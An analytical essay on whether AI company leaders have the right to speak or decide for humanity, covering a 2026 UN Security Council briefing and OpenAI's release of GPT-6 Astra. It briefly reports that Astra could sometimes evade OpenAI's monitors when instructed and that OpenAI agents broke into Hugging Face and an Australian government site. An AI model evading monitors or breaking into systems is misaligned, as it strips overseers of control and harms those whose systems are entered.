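On 23 September 2026 France convened a UN Security Council meeting on AI and international security. Altman, Amodei and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio briefed the 15 members, along with Clément Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) says that the executives "pleaded" with the UN to save the world, or at least its people. Amodei warned that AI could be a risk to all of humanity. He proposed agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and common standards for testing models. Altman asked for shared ways to measure what AI can do and to report incidents, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

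Both men represented their own companies, and they sometimes spoke as if for the industry, as when Altman said what it must not do. They often spoke about humanity, but neither said he had come on its behalf. Nor do the Council's rules imply such a role. Outsiders normally address it as advisers under rule 39, which lets it invite people it considers competent to give it information or other assistance.

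Altman and Amodei had authority from their boards to speak for OpenAI and Anthropic. France's invitation let them address the room but didn't authorise them to speak for anyone outside it. Nobody had authorised them to speak for the AI industry either, and its members didn't agree with each other. Delangue told the Council that the world needs open-source AI "more than ever", as Mint's *AI at UNGA 2026* (2026) reports, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic keep their best models closed.

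Some of the audience accepted the executives' message. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said, "We cannot ignore them because they are right." But their message was largely that governments should not leave the problem to them, so it would be strange to treat his agreement as appointing them.

Governments could reject the executives' proposals, and the US government did. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that worries about controlling AI were no reason to constrain it with new global institutions. The public had no comparable way to object. A Kenyan nurse who thought Altman had got her hopes and fears wrong could complain online, but she couldn't recall him or send someone else in his place.

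The AI leaders had considerable conflicts of interest, not all of them commercial. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), had set out the company's campaign for mandatory national safety rules, and for state laws in the meantime, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. OpenAI has a commercial interest in those rules. It had also harmed some of the people it was advising. Its agents had broken into Delangue's company, Hugging Face, in July. While the Council was meeting, Australia's prime minister told reporters that an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government website in June and read non-public files, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. Delangue's plea for open models suited Hugging Face, and Amodei mentioned a molecular discovery by his company, Anthropic.

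However, both men were asking for limits on their own companies, and listeners generally give extra weight to statements against the speaker's interest, depending on how much the speaker risks by making them. President Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, so the executives could be fairly sure that the country where they do business would not grant the request soon. But they were also contradicting a president who could make life hard for them, and saying nothing would have been safer. The appeal is decent evidence that they take the danger seriously, but weaker evidence that they would welcome whatever rules the Council might write.

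Bengio's presence eased the concern that company executives were crowding out other voices. He told the Council not to accept the companies' claim that competition has trapped them. "The race is not a law of nature," he said, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. Altman had partly conceded this by saying that companies had slowed down alone before and would do so again. But three of the four outside speakers named in these reports were company executives. Reporters put "tech leaders" and "AI chiefs" in their headlines, so someone who read only the headlines might not have learned that Bengio was there. The chief executives took most of the attention, but they may also have enlarged the audience, since fewer people would have noticed the meeting without them.

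The Council had good reason to hear Altman and Amodei as advisers, since they had relevant knowledge, had been invited and spoke with a critic in the room. But nobody had authorised them to represent humanity, there was little evidence that people accepted them as representatives, and nobody could have dismissed them from that role.

### A minister and a campaign

Miliband is a useful comparison because he also spoke about the fate of the world. He represents the British public, or more precisely the voters of Doncaster North, who elected him to Parliament. Nobody elected him foreign secretary, but the prime minister appointed him and can dismiss him, and the House of Commons can bring down the whole government. Voters may wait years for an election, but they can then remove both men. Miliband also has interests in AI, since his government wants AI investment and hopes to make AI central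 to its G20 presidency next year. And Britain's permanent seat on the UN Security Council gives its ministers far more influence there than Liberia's ambassador has.

He still passes the questions about standing easily, as long as he speaks for Britain. If he claimed to speak for humanity, he would fail them for much the same reasons as Altman. Elections give people a limited mandate. Kratsios, whom nobody elected, has a weaker mandate through the president who appointed him. Fu Cong, China's ambassador, is a harder case. He plainly had his government's authority, but Chinese citizens can't vote that government out, so he had the right to speak for the Chinese state and a much more doubtful claim to speak for its people.

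Team Human has no elected members. Its name suggests that it represents all of humanity, but its actual constituency is the people who sign its statement. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, will deliver their signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels. Each signer authorises the campaign to make that one statement. Anyone who dislikes it can decline to sign, and if few people sign, the campaign will have little to deliver. This is roughly the kind of non-electoral authorisation that Montanaro has in mind.

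The campaign also advertises that its creators have more than 300 million subscribers. That number measures their reach, but someone who subscribed to watch videos of a squirrel obstacle course has not endorsed the creator's views on international agreements. The creators may also benefit from the publicity, and their campaign could drown out smaller groups with different demands. So it would be a mistake to call Team Human the voice of humanity. Unlike Altman's "Team Humanity", a phrase with no sign-up page, it can truthfully claim to speak for its signatories, and that claim gets stronger or weaker as people join or stay away.

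### Does wealth disqualify a speaker?

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, drew on a common feeling that the very rich are the wrong people to talk about what everyone needs when he complained about "the whims of a few billionaires". The simplest version of this objection is that AI leaders shouldn't speak for society because they are rich, powerful and unelected. Defenders can easily answer that scientists and campaigners are also unelected, and that some of them, such as Bono, are very rich. If being unelected disqualified people, the Council shouldn't have let Bengio speak.

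The reply rebuts that version of the argument. But the complaint about wealth also includes worries about conflicts of interest, unequal access to audiences and a lack of shared experience, and the reply addresses each differently.

Someone has a *conflict of interest* when they stand to gain from giving advice that might be bad for the people receiving it. This depends more on their stake in the question than on how rich they are. A junior lobbyist with little money has a conflict when she argues for her employer's tax break, while a retired billionaire who has sold all his shares may have none. Altman once told an interviewer that he had enough money already, and that he wanted an interesting life, impact and "access to be in the conversation", according to Fast Company Middle East. Even if that is true, he has a conflict, because a rule that slowed OpenAI down or gave its decisions to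 someone else would take those things away from him.

Experts and campaigners have conflicts of interest too. A safety researcher may need grants, and a campaign group may raise more money when people are frightened. But an AI leader runs the business that the rules would govern, and has legal duties to it. OpenAI (2026) says that the same principles shape how it builds AI and how it engages in public policy, and it puts its mission to benefit all of humanity first in both. A company that presents its lobbying as part of such a mission makes it harder to tell its own interests from humanity's. So the worry about AI leaders' conflicts of interest still stands, but only on subjects where they have something to gain or lose. Amodei's stake is a reason to check what he says about whether AI could help someone build a biological weapon against other evidence, and a reason not to give him the final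 say on who should be allowed to build advanced AI.

The day after the briefing, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping held talks at the White House that covered AI, and then attended a dinner with technology executives including Musk, Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos and Altman, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Most people with a view on AI will never get that close to either president, and this worry about *unequal access* is the one that holds up best. Famous campaigners also have unusual access, but they mostly get it by persuading people, who can stop listening. AI leaders get invited because they control something that governments want or fear, so they would keep their access even if their customers had no interest in their opinions.

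The hosts should answer complaints about unequal access, because they can invite others. Unequal access doesn't show that Altman's advice is wrong or that he shouldn't have attended. In September 2025 the Council held an open debate on AI, summarised in the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. One briefer was Yejin Choi, a computer scientist at Stanford. In *A Call for Expanding the AI Frontier for All*, Choi (2025) said she grew up in South Korea and had spent more than two decades studying how machines might interpret the world as people do. Nobody had elected her, but she didn't need to be elected to describe her own field.

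Around 1900, many white politicians and donors treated the educator Booker T. Washington as the spokesman for Black Americans and consulted him about whom to appoint and which schools to fund. In *The Souls of Black Folk* (1903), W. E. B. Du Bois complained that Washington's honest critics were being hushed. Powerful people had settled on one man to listen to, which was a problem even though Washington did a great deal of good and shared the experience of the people he spoke for much more closely than any AI leader shares the public's.

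*Lack of shared experience* is the weakest ground for disqualifying someone. It appeals to what Pitkin called descriptive representation, in which a representative resembles the people represented. She pointed out that we can infer very little about what someone will do from whom they resemble. Taken strictly, a requirement of shared experience would also stop adults from speaking for young children. And no one's life resembles that of humanity as a whole, including Bengio's and a typical member of parliament's.

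Experience matters more for some claims than for others. An engineer doesn't need to have been poor to estimate the chance that a model will escape its testing environment. But someone who says that people ought to accept some bad things for AI's benefits is weighing losses that may fall mainly on others, and a very rich man may misjudge what it is like to lose a job at 55. Alcoff would advise asking how his position bears on what he is saying, and then asking workers of that age what losing their jobs would mean for them.

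### Does it help to admit having no mandate?

AI leaders have been disclaiming authority for years. In 2016 Altman told the New Yorker that if he weren't involved in AI himself, he would be asking why these people got to decide what happened to him. Lederer (2023) reported in *Exec tells first UN council meeting that big tech can’t be trusted* that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, told the Security Council that it could not rely on a handful of companies to guarantee the safety of AI. Asked whether the world should trust him, Altman replied, "You shouldn't", and pointed out that his board could fire him. The board did fire him a few months later, but he soon returned. Altman (2026) wrote in *Our principles* that OpenAI deserves an enormous amount of scrutiny. Amodei's answer of "no one" to Cooper is another example.

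These admissions have some value. A speaker who says he has no mandate is no longer falsely claiming one, so his listeners can treat what follows as advice. Governments also benefit from hearing the companies themselves say that voluntary promises won't be enough, and Miliband used their testimony this way.

But admitting that you lack permission to speak for society doesn't give you that permission, though it is more honest than pretending to have it. Alcoff makes a related complaint about speakers who confess their privilege and then carry on exactly as planned, leaving listeners to work out what difference the confession should make. On Salkin's account, a disclaimer may not even stop someone from being a representative, because the audience confers that role. If ministers go on treating Altman as the person who knows what the public needs from AI, he has a representative's influence and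 duties even if he has disclaimed the role.

A disclaimer can increase an AI leader's influence, whether or not it is sincere. People tend to trust someone who admits his limits, and a chief executive who asks not to be trusted seems more trustworthy than one who demands trust.

Altman wrote that democratic processes should make the key decisions about AI, so that they are "not just made by AI labs". He told the Security Council that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", according to The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*. The words "just" and "alone" leave the companies a share in those decisions. His line to the G7 was stronger: "We develop the technology, and the citizens of the free world make the rules." That gives the companies no share in making the rules, though it leaves open who decides what to develop.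 Asked about concentrated power in New Delhi in February, he had called for the world to "heavily democratise" AI by putting the tools in people's hands, according to Metro Vaartha's *I share concerns about concentrated AI power*. People who have the tools may be better off than people without them, but using a product doesn't give them a vote on it.

Liebeskind raised another difficulty in 2023, writing that Altman was putting himself in a position "to decide who will get to decide", even if he never wrote the rules himself. His proposals bear her out to some extent, because the people he would consult keep changing. In 2016 he said that OpenAI was looking for a way to let "wide swaths of the world" elect representatives to a new governance board. By 2023 he was imagining delegates from major governments. In July 2026 he called for a US-led forum of government representatives, technical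 experts and others, which would make AI available to countries and companies that took part and followed the rules, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). An elected world board may have been impractical, and governments could at least set up a forum. But the first scheme would have given most of the world's people a vote, and many of them have no elected government to represent them in the forum. OpenAI never created the elected board, and the people who would have voted for it had no way to make OpenAI do so.

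## What could give a company the right to decide for everyone?

A company can make decisions for people without claiming to speak for them. On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach "Critical", the top level of hacking ability on its own scale, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). Astra's customers chose to use it, but by releasing it OpenAI also decided for people who made no such choice, such as a hospital patient whose records a hacker might steal with Astra's help.

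Defenders of AI companies give five reasons why a company might have the right to make such decisions: it owns the technology and sells it to willing buyers, it understands the technology best, someone worse would otherwise build it, the results will be good, and the company has committed itself to a public mission. Critics draw on several theories of power, so they don't all object to the same thing.

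### Property and willing buyers

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a million basketball fans who each choose to pay 25 cents to watch Wilt Chamberlain play. Chamberlain ends up $250,000 richer, and nobody can complain, because every fan was free to spend the money on something else. A frontier AI company can argue that it needs a public mandate no more than Chamberlain did, because investors chose to fund it, engineers chose to work there and customers chose to pay. Property also protects people from the state, and requiring public permission for every important invention would give officials enormous power.

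A customer can accept a risk for herself but not for her neighbour. Suppose 100 million customers each gain $100 from a model, for a total of $10 billion, and its release carries a 1% chance of doing $2 trillion of damage to other people, an expected loss of $20 billion. Each customer has good reason to buy, even though the expected loss is twice the total gain. The price doesn't reflect this risk because the potential victims take no part in the sale. If the gains were larger than the expected losses, the release might be worthwhile, but the people at risk still wouldn't have agreed to it.

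A defender can reply that everyone imposes risks on strangers. Airlines fly over people who never bought a ticket, and nobody could drive if driving required every pedestrian's consent. Nozick himself asked how small a risk must be for imposing it to violate nobody's rights, and he found no easy answer. The legal scholar George Fletcher suggested in 1972 that it matters whether the risk is reciprocal. Drivers endanger one another about equally, under speed limits and insurance rules that a legislature made. A company that releases a dangerous model imposes far more risk on a stranger than the stranger imposes on the company. The company may also be unable to pay for the damage. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic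 damage. The threat of a lawsuit deters a company less if it would go bankrupt before compensating everyone.

Defenders also point out that a customer who dislikes a company's rules can leave. Elizabeth Anderson considers a similar argument about employers in *Private Government* (2017). In her view, government exists wherever some people can give others orders and punish them for disobeying, so a boss governs his workers. That government is *private* if the workers have no say in it and the boss can tell them it is none of their business. She argues that the workers' freedom to quit doesn't change this, since Mussolini was still a dictator even though Italians could emigrate. Her argument applies to an AI company's staff, and more loosely to a business that has built its product on one company's model and would collapse without it. But it doesn't cover the hospital patient, because OpenAI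 gives her no orders.

The patient's complaint rests on the *all-affected principle*, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. The principle can't be right if taken literally. Nozick pointed out that if four men propose to a woman, her answer will deeply affect all of them, but none of them should get a vote. The political theorist Robert Goodin took the principle more seriously in 2007 and argued that it would give everyone in the world a vote on everything, since almost any decision might affect anyone.

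The principle is more plausible if it covers only serious threats to interests protected by a right. The patient has a right that nobody endanger her life or livelihood, whereas the rejected suitors never had a right to what they lost. This narrower version gives a say to people whom Astra might harm, but not to everyone who dislikes AI-generated art. Having a say needn't mean voting, since a regulator or court could protect the patient's interests. Some theorists restrict the principle further, to people who must obey the decision-maker's rules. That would cover OpenAI's users but leave out the patient, who arguably has the stronger complaint.

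### Does knowing more give someone the right to decide?

Jason Brennan argues in *Against Democracy* (2016) that people have a right to competent decision-makers when the stakes are high. We would object if a jury convicted someone without looking at the evidence. Perhaps we should also object if voters who can't judge whether a model is safe decide what happens to it. Judging a model's safety can take specialist knowledge. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the model took 29 hours to break into a web browser. OpenAI's specialists then found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the normal protections, something few legislators would have noticed. The specialists asked the model to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours.

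In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund accepts that some people know more than others about what should be done, but he thinks it is a fallacy to infer from this alone that they should have authority. His reply to them is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Authority over others needs a justification that all reasonable points of view could accept, and reasonable people disagree about who the experts are. Estlund is writing about the power to command, but it is the same fallacy to infer from someone's expertise alone that they may impose a risk on others. A chemist who owns a factory may know more about its fumes than anyone else in town, but that doesn't entitle him to decide how much of them his neighbours should breathe.

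Democracies let experts make important decisions, such as central bankers setting interest rates. But a legislature created the central bank, set its goals and can change the law if it does badly, whereas nobody gave OpenAI's engineers that kind of job.

Expertise also covers only part of the decision. An engineer can estimate how likely a model is to help someone attack a power grid, but not how much of that risk other people should bear in exchange for the benefits. California's 2025 law on frontier AI counts an incident as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI says it set the bar high to focus on the worst risks and handles smaller ones by other means. That is reasonable, but no experiment could show which threshold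 is right.

Estlund's argument helps the critics, but it could also be used against them. He thinks democratic decisions have authority partly because democratic procedures tend to do better than chance. If legislatures did worse than chance on AI, his case for obeying them would weaken, though that wouldn't give a company their authority.

### "If we don't build it, someone worse will"

In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't stop itself from developing AI. If so, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first".

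This is a serious moral argument. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a chemist, George, who needs work and hears of a job researching chemical and biological weapons. George hates the idea, but if he refuses, a keener man will take the job and push the research faster. Judged only by its effects, George's refusal makes the world worse. Williams thought George could still be right to refuse because it matters to people what they themselves do, but that reason doesn't help anyone killed by the other man's weapons.

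Every competitor can argue that it should build powerful AI because its rivals are less careful, so the argument can't show which of them should be in charge. OpenAI's founders wanted an alternative to Google. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, and their company describes itself as a bet that safety-focused developers should be at the frontier if powerful AI is coming anyway. In 2023 Musk announced that he would create a "third option" to compete with Google and OpenAI. If five companies each believe that all their rivals are less careful, at least four of them are wrong. American companies make similar arguments about China, and a Chinese executive could make them about America.

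Joining the race can also make it more dangerous, because another competitor may make everyone hurry. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% if the present leader wins and 10% if a more careful newcomer does, and the newcomer has a one-in-four chance of winning. If nothing else changed, the newcomer's entry would cut the overall risk from 20% to 17.5%. But if the added hurry raised the risk by three percentage points, the total would be 20.5%, slightly worse than if the newcomer had stayed out. These numbers are invented, and the real ones are hard to know. A founder who wants to start a company is badly placed to estimate them.

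OpenAI has written a version of this argument into its rules. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must first judge that doing so won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. When OpenAI published this clause, Fortune (2025) contrasted it with an earlier promise not to release anything above "medium" risk, although that promise had applied to a model's rating after safeguards. The conditions are sensible, but the last one only requires OpenAI to be more careful than the least careful developer, so if that developer cuts its safeguards, OpenAI can cut its own and still meet it.

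Even if necessity is a good argument, it may only excuse what a company does rather than justify it. Someone who justifies an act claims that it was right, while someone who excuses it admits that it was wrong but asks for less blame. Courts have had to decide whether necessity is a justification or an excuse. In a 1910 Minnesota case, a crew kept their ship tied to a dock during a storm, and the ship battered the dock. The court found that the crew had acted prudently but still made the shipowner pay for the damage. In England in 1884, two shipwrecked sailors who had killed and eaten a cabin boy pleaded necessity. The court convicted them of murder, though the Crown reduced their death sentences to six months in prison.

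A company that trains a risky model because its rivals will do so anyway is like the shipowner if the worst outcome is damage it can pay for, and like the sailors if it risks strangers' lives. Its claim of necessity is weaker than either of theirs because it helped create the emergency by joining the race. Even a valid claim would not give it authority over others, just as being allowed to use the dock during the storm did not entitle the shipowner to run the harbour.

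### Is AGI inevitable?

The argument from necessity assumes that someone will build advanced AI whatever any one company does. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, attacks this assumption in its 2025 report *Artificial Power*, which calls the mythology around AGI "the argument to end all arguments". If people treat AGI as certain to arrive, they can discuss only how to prepare for it, and a decision by a few companies starts to look inevitable.

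That criticism is right about the companies as a group, but less so about each company. Anthropic can't make Google stop, so it faces Google's progress as something almost fixed. But Google can choose whether to keep going, and the leading companies together, or the governments that could regulate them, can choose what the whole group does.

Countries have held back useful technologies before. In 2022 the researcher Katja Grace listed many examples, including human cloning and several kinds of medical research. Restraint can also fail. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and secretly expanded its programme, and in 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of gene-edited babies, though a Chinese court later sent him to prison. AI may be harder to restrain than any of these, because it is enormously profitable and a given level of ability gets cheaper to reach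 every year. So the people who say that somebody will eventually build AGI may well be right, but this long-run claim doesn't show that a particular company has to build it now, at its present speed.

### Do good results settle the matter?

About ten million people die of cancer each year. If a treatment could save a tenth of them and AI made it available a year earlier, that would save a million lives, and a company that spent that year waiting for the world's permission would have let those people die. The philosopher Richard Arneson thinks political power should be allocated in whatever way produces the best results. On a similar view of companies, OpenAI needs no further justification for deciding for everyone if it decides well.

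Seth Lazar thinks there is. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes without their being able to do the same in return. Someone who uses power to *govern* settles and enforces the rules by which an institution works. Companies do this as well as states, for example when a platform decides which posts people will see. When the stakes are high and someone governs, Lazar says, they must be able to answer three questions:

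- What are they using the power for?
- How do they use it? They should keep within limits and apply known rules consistently, and people should be able to challenge their decisions and ultimately replace them.
- Who are they to use it? Competence isn't enough, and they need authorisation through a democratic process.

A company that gets good results has answered only the question of what its power is for. Lazar assumes rather than proves that the authority to govern must come from democratic authorisation, so someone who shares Arneson's view could reject Lazar's question about who decides.

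Lazar also argues that those who govern owe explanations to the whole political community, as well as to the individuals their decisions affect. He imagines a town that uses a computer to pick 100 litter constables at random, tells only the people chosen and keeps no record. The next day a constable orders a resident to pick up some litter but can't show that he has any authority. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give him any. He reasons that people can't authorise power they can't see, or notice when it exceeds its limits. Those who govern needn't explain every decision in detail, but a reasonably competent citizen should be able to find out whether they have the right to govern and are sticking to the rules.

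This theory fits an AI company best when the company decides what its assistant will tell or refuse to tell hundreds of millions of users. The theory fits the case of the hospital patient less well, because endangering someone isn't the same as governing her. Lazar thinks any power over other people needs some justification, but he reserves the strictest standards for power that governs.

Lazar concedes that a good enough end can outweigh the lack of authority. Even then, he says, the people who had no say are still owed something, and the excuse works only if there was no less objectionable way to do comparable good. A company that points to the million lives therefore also has to show that they would have been lost if it had asked people first. It has to make that case before anyone knows the results, and some of the executives who promise cures have signed a warning that AI could cause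 human extinction.

Social media offers some evidence that people object to power nobody authorised, even when it is useful. Abiri (2026) notes in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* that the platforms made it much easier for people to publish and organise, yet the public still questioned why a handful of companies should control who gets seen. Abiri uses "legitimacy" in the social scientists' sense, so his example shows only that people object, and an argument like Lazar's is needed to show that they are right to.

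### Companies as stewards

Some private bodies do important work for the whole world without a public vote, and few people object. The governing members of the International Committee of the Red Cross, which visits prisoners of war, are all Swiss and choose their own successors. OpenAI and Anthropic also have public missions, and they can point to sacrifices they have made, which are better evidence of good stewardship than a mission statement. Shortly after releasing Astra, OpenAI decided not to release its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" on safety, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

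Philip Pettit, whose books *Republicanism* (1997) and *On the People's Terms* (2012) did most to revive the idea of freedom as non-domination, would ask who controls the steward. A kind steward who answers only to himself is in the same position as a gentle slave-master. In his view, a tax takes people's money but doesn't dominate them if they share control of the government that sets it. His rough test is whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or deference. When Ulysses had himself tied to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens safely, it worked because his crew had orders to ignore any request to untie him. A company that writes its own safety rules isn't bound in this way, because it can also rewrite them.

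Lazar rejects Pettit's ideal because he thinks it is neither possible nor desirable to remove every possibility of interference. Other critics have pointed out that any large enough group of neighbours could gang up on someone. Lazar would rather ask how likely wrongful interference is. This makes stewardship count for more, since a company with a good record is probably less likely to do harm. But a good record doesn't make the company and the public equals or give people a share in shaping their own society, both of which Lazar thinks matter too.

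A steward can submit to outside review, as Meta did when it set up its Oversight Board to hear appeals about the posts it removes. Abiri thinks such bodies can make a company's decisions fairer but don't justify its having that power in the first place. The Red Cross has a justification for its wartime role, even though its members choose their own successors, because states gave it that role in the Geneva Conventions, which every state has ratified.

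### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI set the threshold that Astra crossed. Under its rules of April 2025, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can invent and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal. The rules required OpenAI to halt development at that point until it had specified good enough safeguards. OpenAI wrote in the same document that it expected to update the rules before any model got that far. On 18 August 2026 it was still rewriting them, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and two weeks later it applied the 2025 definition to Astra. Governments had some influence. In May, OpenAI (2026) had explained how its practices fitted California's law and a European code of practice, but it said its own framework remained the foundation.

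OpenAI also judged whether Astra had crossed the threshold and whether it was safe to release. A group of company leaders recommends a decision, top management accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the process. OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, that it could not rule out a Critical rating. It paused work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed the rating and declared the safeguards sufficient. OpenAI released Astra two days later.

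OpenAI doesn't seem to have been lenient in judging the danger from Astra. Irregular, an outside security firm, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's specialists watched Astra break into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and the company relied on this more alarming evidence.

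The safeguards are harder for outsiders to assess. When testers tried to trick Astra into helping with forbidden hacking, it refused 91.5% of the time, up from 59% for its predecessor, and there were other layers of protection in case it didn't refuse. But OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to. The full report on the safeguards is private, partly because attackers could learn from it. Lazar's standard allows some secrecy for that reason, but a citizen who wanted to know whether OpenAI had met its own condition for resuming development would mostly have to trust the company.

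Much of the risk fell on people who weren't customers. The catastrophes OpenAI considered included a self-spreading attack on widely used software, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and a break-in to the international financial system costing billions of dollars. Non-customers also stood to benefit, because OpenAI told software makers about flaws Astra had found so they could fix them, and it initially gave only a group of testers access to the most advanced hacking abilities. Customers faced a smaller burden. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards could wrongly interrupt their work, including work unrelated to security.

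OpenAI's board and management were among the few who could have stopped Astra's release. Employees could raise concerns, outside testers could report what they found, and customers could go elsewhere. The Trump administration reviewed Astra before its release, in a voluntary process that can give officials up to 30 days with a model. "But we of course did it," Altman said, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra*. The White House hasn't published the rules for these reviews. A president has many ways to put pressure on a company that ignores his officials' advice, so the review may have been more of a check than its voluntary status suggests. The European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model in its own market under the EU's AI Act. A hospital in Nairobi had no way to object beforehand. After an attack, it could try to sue if it could prove which model the attacker had used.

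OpenAI may have been right to release Astra. It justified the release by saying that its safeguards were good enough, not that a rival had left it no choice, and the delays suggest that it took its role as a steward seriously. This is evidence that it decided carefully. But OpenAI also stood to profit from the release, and no outsider with clear power to block it had to agree that the remaining risk was acceptable.

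### Governments have foreigners too

If American officials had held a veto over Astra and approved it, the hospital in Nairobi would still have had no say, because Kenyans don't vote in American elections. Democracies have imposed terrible risks on foreigners. In March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in the Marshall Islands, and the fallout sickened islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. A defender of OpenAI can fairly say that critics are asking it for global authorisation that no government has.

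The argument that the US government also lacks the right to decide for people abroad is a good reply to anyone who thinks that handing it the decision would make that decision legitimate for the whole world. The political theorist Arash Abizadeh argues that even a democratic state owes a justification to the foreigners it coerces at its borders, and the all-affected principle leads to a similar conclusion about risk. But even if the US government has no right to decide for Kenyans, that doesn't give OpenAI the right to do so.

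An elected government, though, has authorisation from some of the people its decision affects, while OpenAI has none from anyone outside the company. Governments can also hold one another responsible. In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a privately owned smelter at Trail, in Canada, damaged farms across the border in Washington State. The farmers had no vote in Canada and no shares in the smelter, but their government took up the case. Canada paid $428,000, and in 1941 an international tribunal ordered limits on the fumes. Kenya could in principle do the same for its hospital, although a cyberattack is harder to trace to one company's model than fumes are to a smelter. Kenya also has much less influence over the United States than the United States had over Canada.

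## Does building advanced AI without consent show contempt for society?

People can do something they have no right to do without showing contempt for anyone. If a woman drives an injured child to hospital in her neighbour's car without asking, she may have no right to the car, but she hasn't shown the neighbour contempt. Critics who accuse AI leaders of contempt for society therefore need to show more than a lack of authorisation.

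Few critics use that word. The Nation did in a 2023 essay, which accused Silicon Valley of "a deeply entrenched contempt for democracy", but its target was the whole industry and its investors. Others make similar accusations in different terms. The philosopher Émile Torres, in Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, calls the companies' conduct tyranny. The journalist Garrison Lovely writes in his newsletter, Obsolete, that Dario Amodei made a "nonconsensual choice to gamble with all of our lives". Paris Marx, who writes the newsletter Disconnect, sees an "anti-human worldview" in Sam Altman and many other Silicon Valley billionaires. These critics rely on four grounds:

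- AI leaders impose a risk of death that they themselves acknowledge.
- They plan to replace people.
- They treat the public as too slow or too ignorant to decide.
- They praise democracy but act without it.

### What would count as contempt?

Contempt is ordinarily a feeling, and outsiders can rarely be sure what a chief executive feels. But people can also fail to respect others without feeling hostile. In "Two Kinds of Respect" (1977), the philosopher Stephen Darwall distinguished *appraisal respect*, a good opinion of someone's character or abilities, from *recognition respect*, which means giving proper weight to the fact that someone is a person when deciding how to act. You can think a colleague is a fool and still knock before entering his office. Similarly, an AI leader might think that voters understand nothing about AI and still accept that the decision is theirs.

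Darwall later used the example of parents who make their child eat broccoli for his health, which nobody objects to. If they try to make him eat it when he is middle-aged, they may care about him just as much, but they are failing to respect him, because what he eats is now up to him.

An arrangement can also be disrespectful. In the 1880s George Pullman, who made railway sleeping cars, built a model town for his workers near Chicago. The houses were better than most workers could find elsewhere, but Pullman owned all of them and set the rules. When business collapsed in 1893, he cut wages but not rents, and the workers went on strike the next year. The social reformer Jane Addams compared him to King Lear, a generous father who couldn't understand why his children weren't grateful. She thought his mistake was to pursue his ideals for the workers without their consent.

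The political theorist Emma Saunders-Hastings makes a related argument about rich donors in *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (2022). She argues that philanthropy is paternalistic when it puts the donor's judgement in place of other people's on matters that those people should decide, even if the donor means well and nobody has to accept the gift.

Neither Darwall nor Saunders-Hastings was writing about AI leaders, and "contempt" is a strong word for an arrangement that might involve no ill will. "Disrespect" or "paternalism" would be more accurate. But a critic can prove a case against the arrangement much more easily than one about leaders' private attitudes. She needs to show only who makes the decision, who bears the consequences, and whether those people can refuse. Her complaint would still stand if a kinder person took over the company.

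### Torres's and Lovely's arguments

Torres argues as follows:

1. Altman and Amodei say that they value democracy.
2. They have never asked the public whether it wants what they are building.
3. The public mostly dislikes AI, and would probably vote to stop.
4. The same leaders say that AI might kill everyone.
5. Anyone who valued democracy would ask people before exposing them to that.

Torres concludes that the leaders don't care what the public wants and are subjecting everybody to a form of tyranny. Torres suggests this is because they are devoted to a future in which people upload their minds to computers and colonise space.

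The weakest step is the move from "the leaders didn't ask" to "the leaders don't care." An executive might not ask because he thinks a worse company would build the technology anyway, or that consulting voters is the government's job. These may be bad reasons, but they aren't indifference. Torres also says that Altman was "outright lying" in 2016 about a plan to let much of the world elect a governance board, but OpenAI's failure to create the board doesn't show that he was insincere at the time. The third premise depends on what surveys can show, and people can dislike AI without wanting to ban it.

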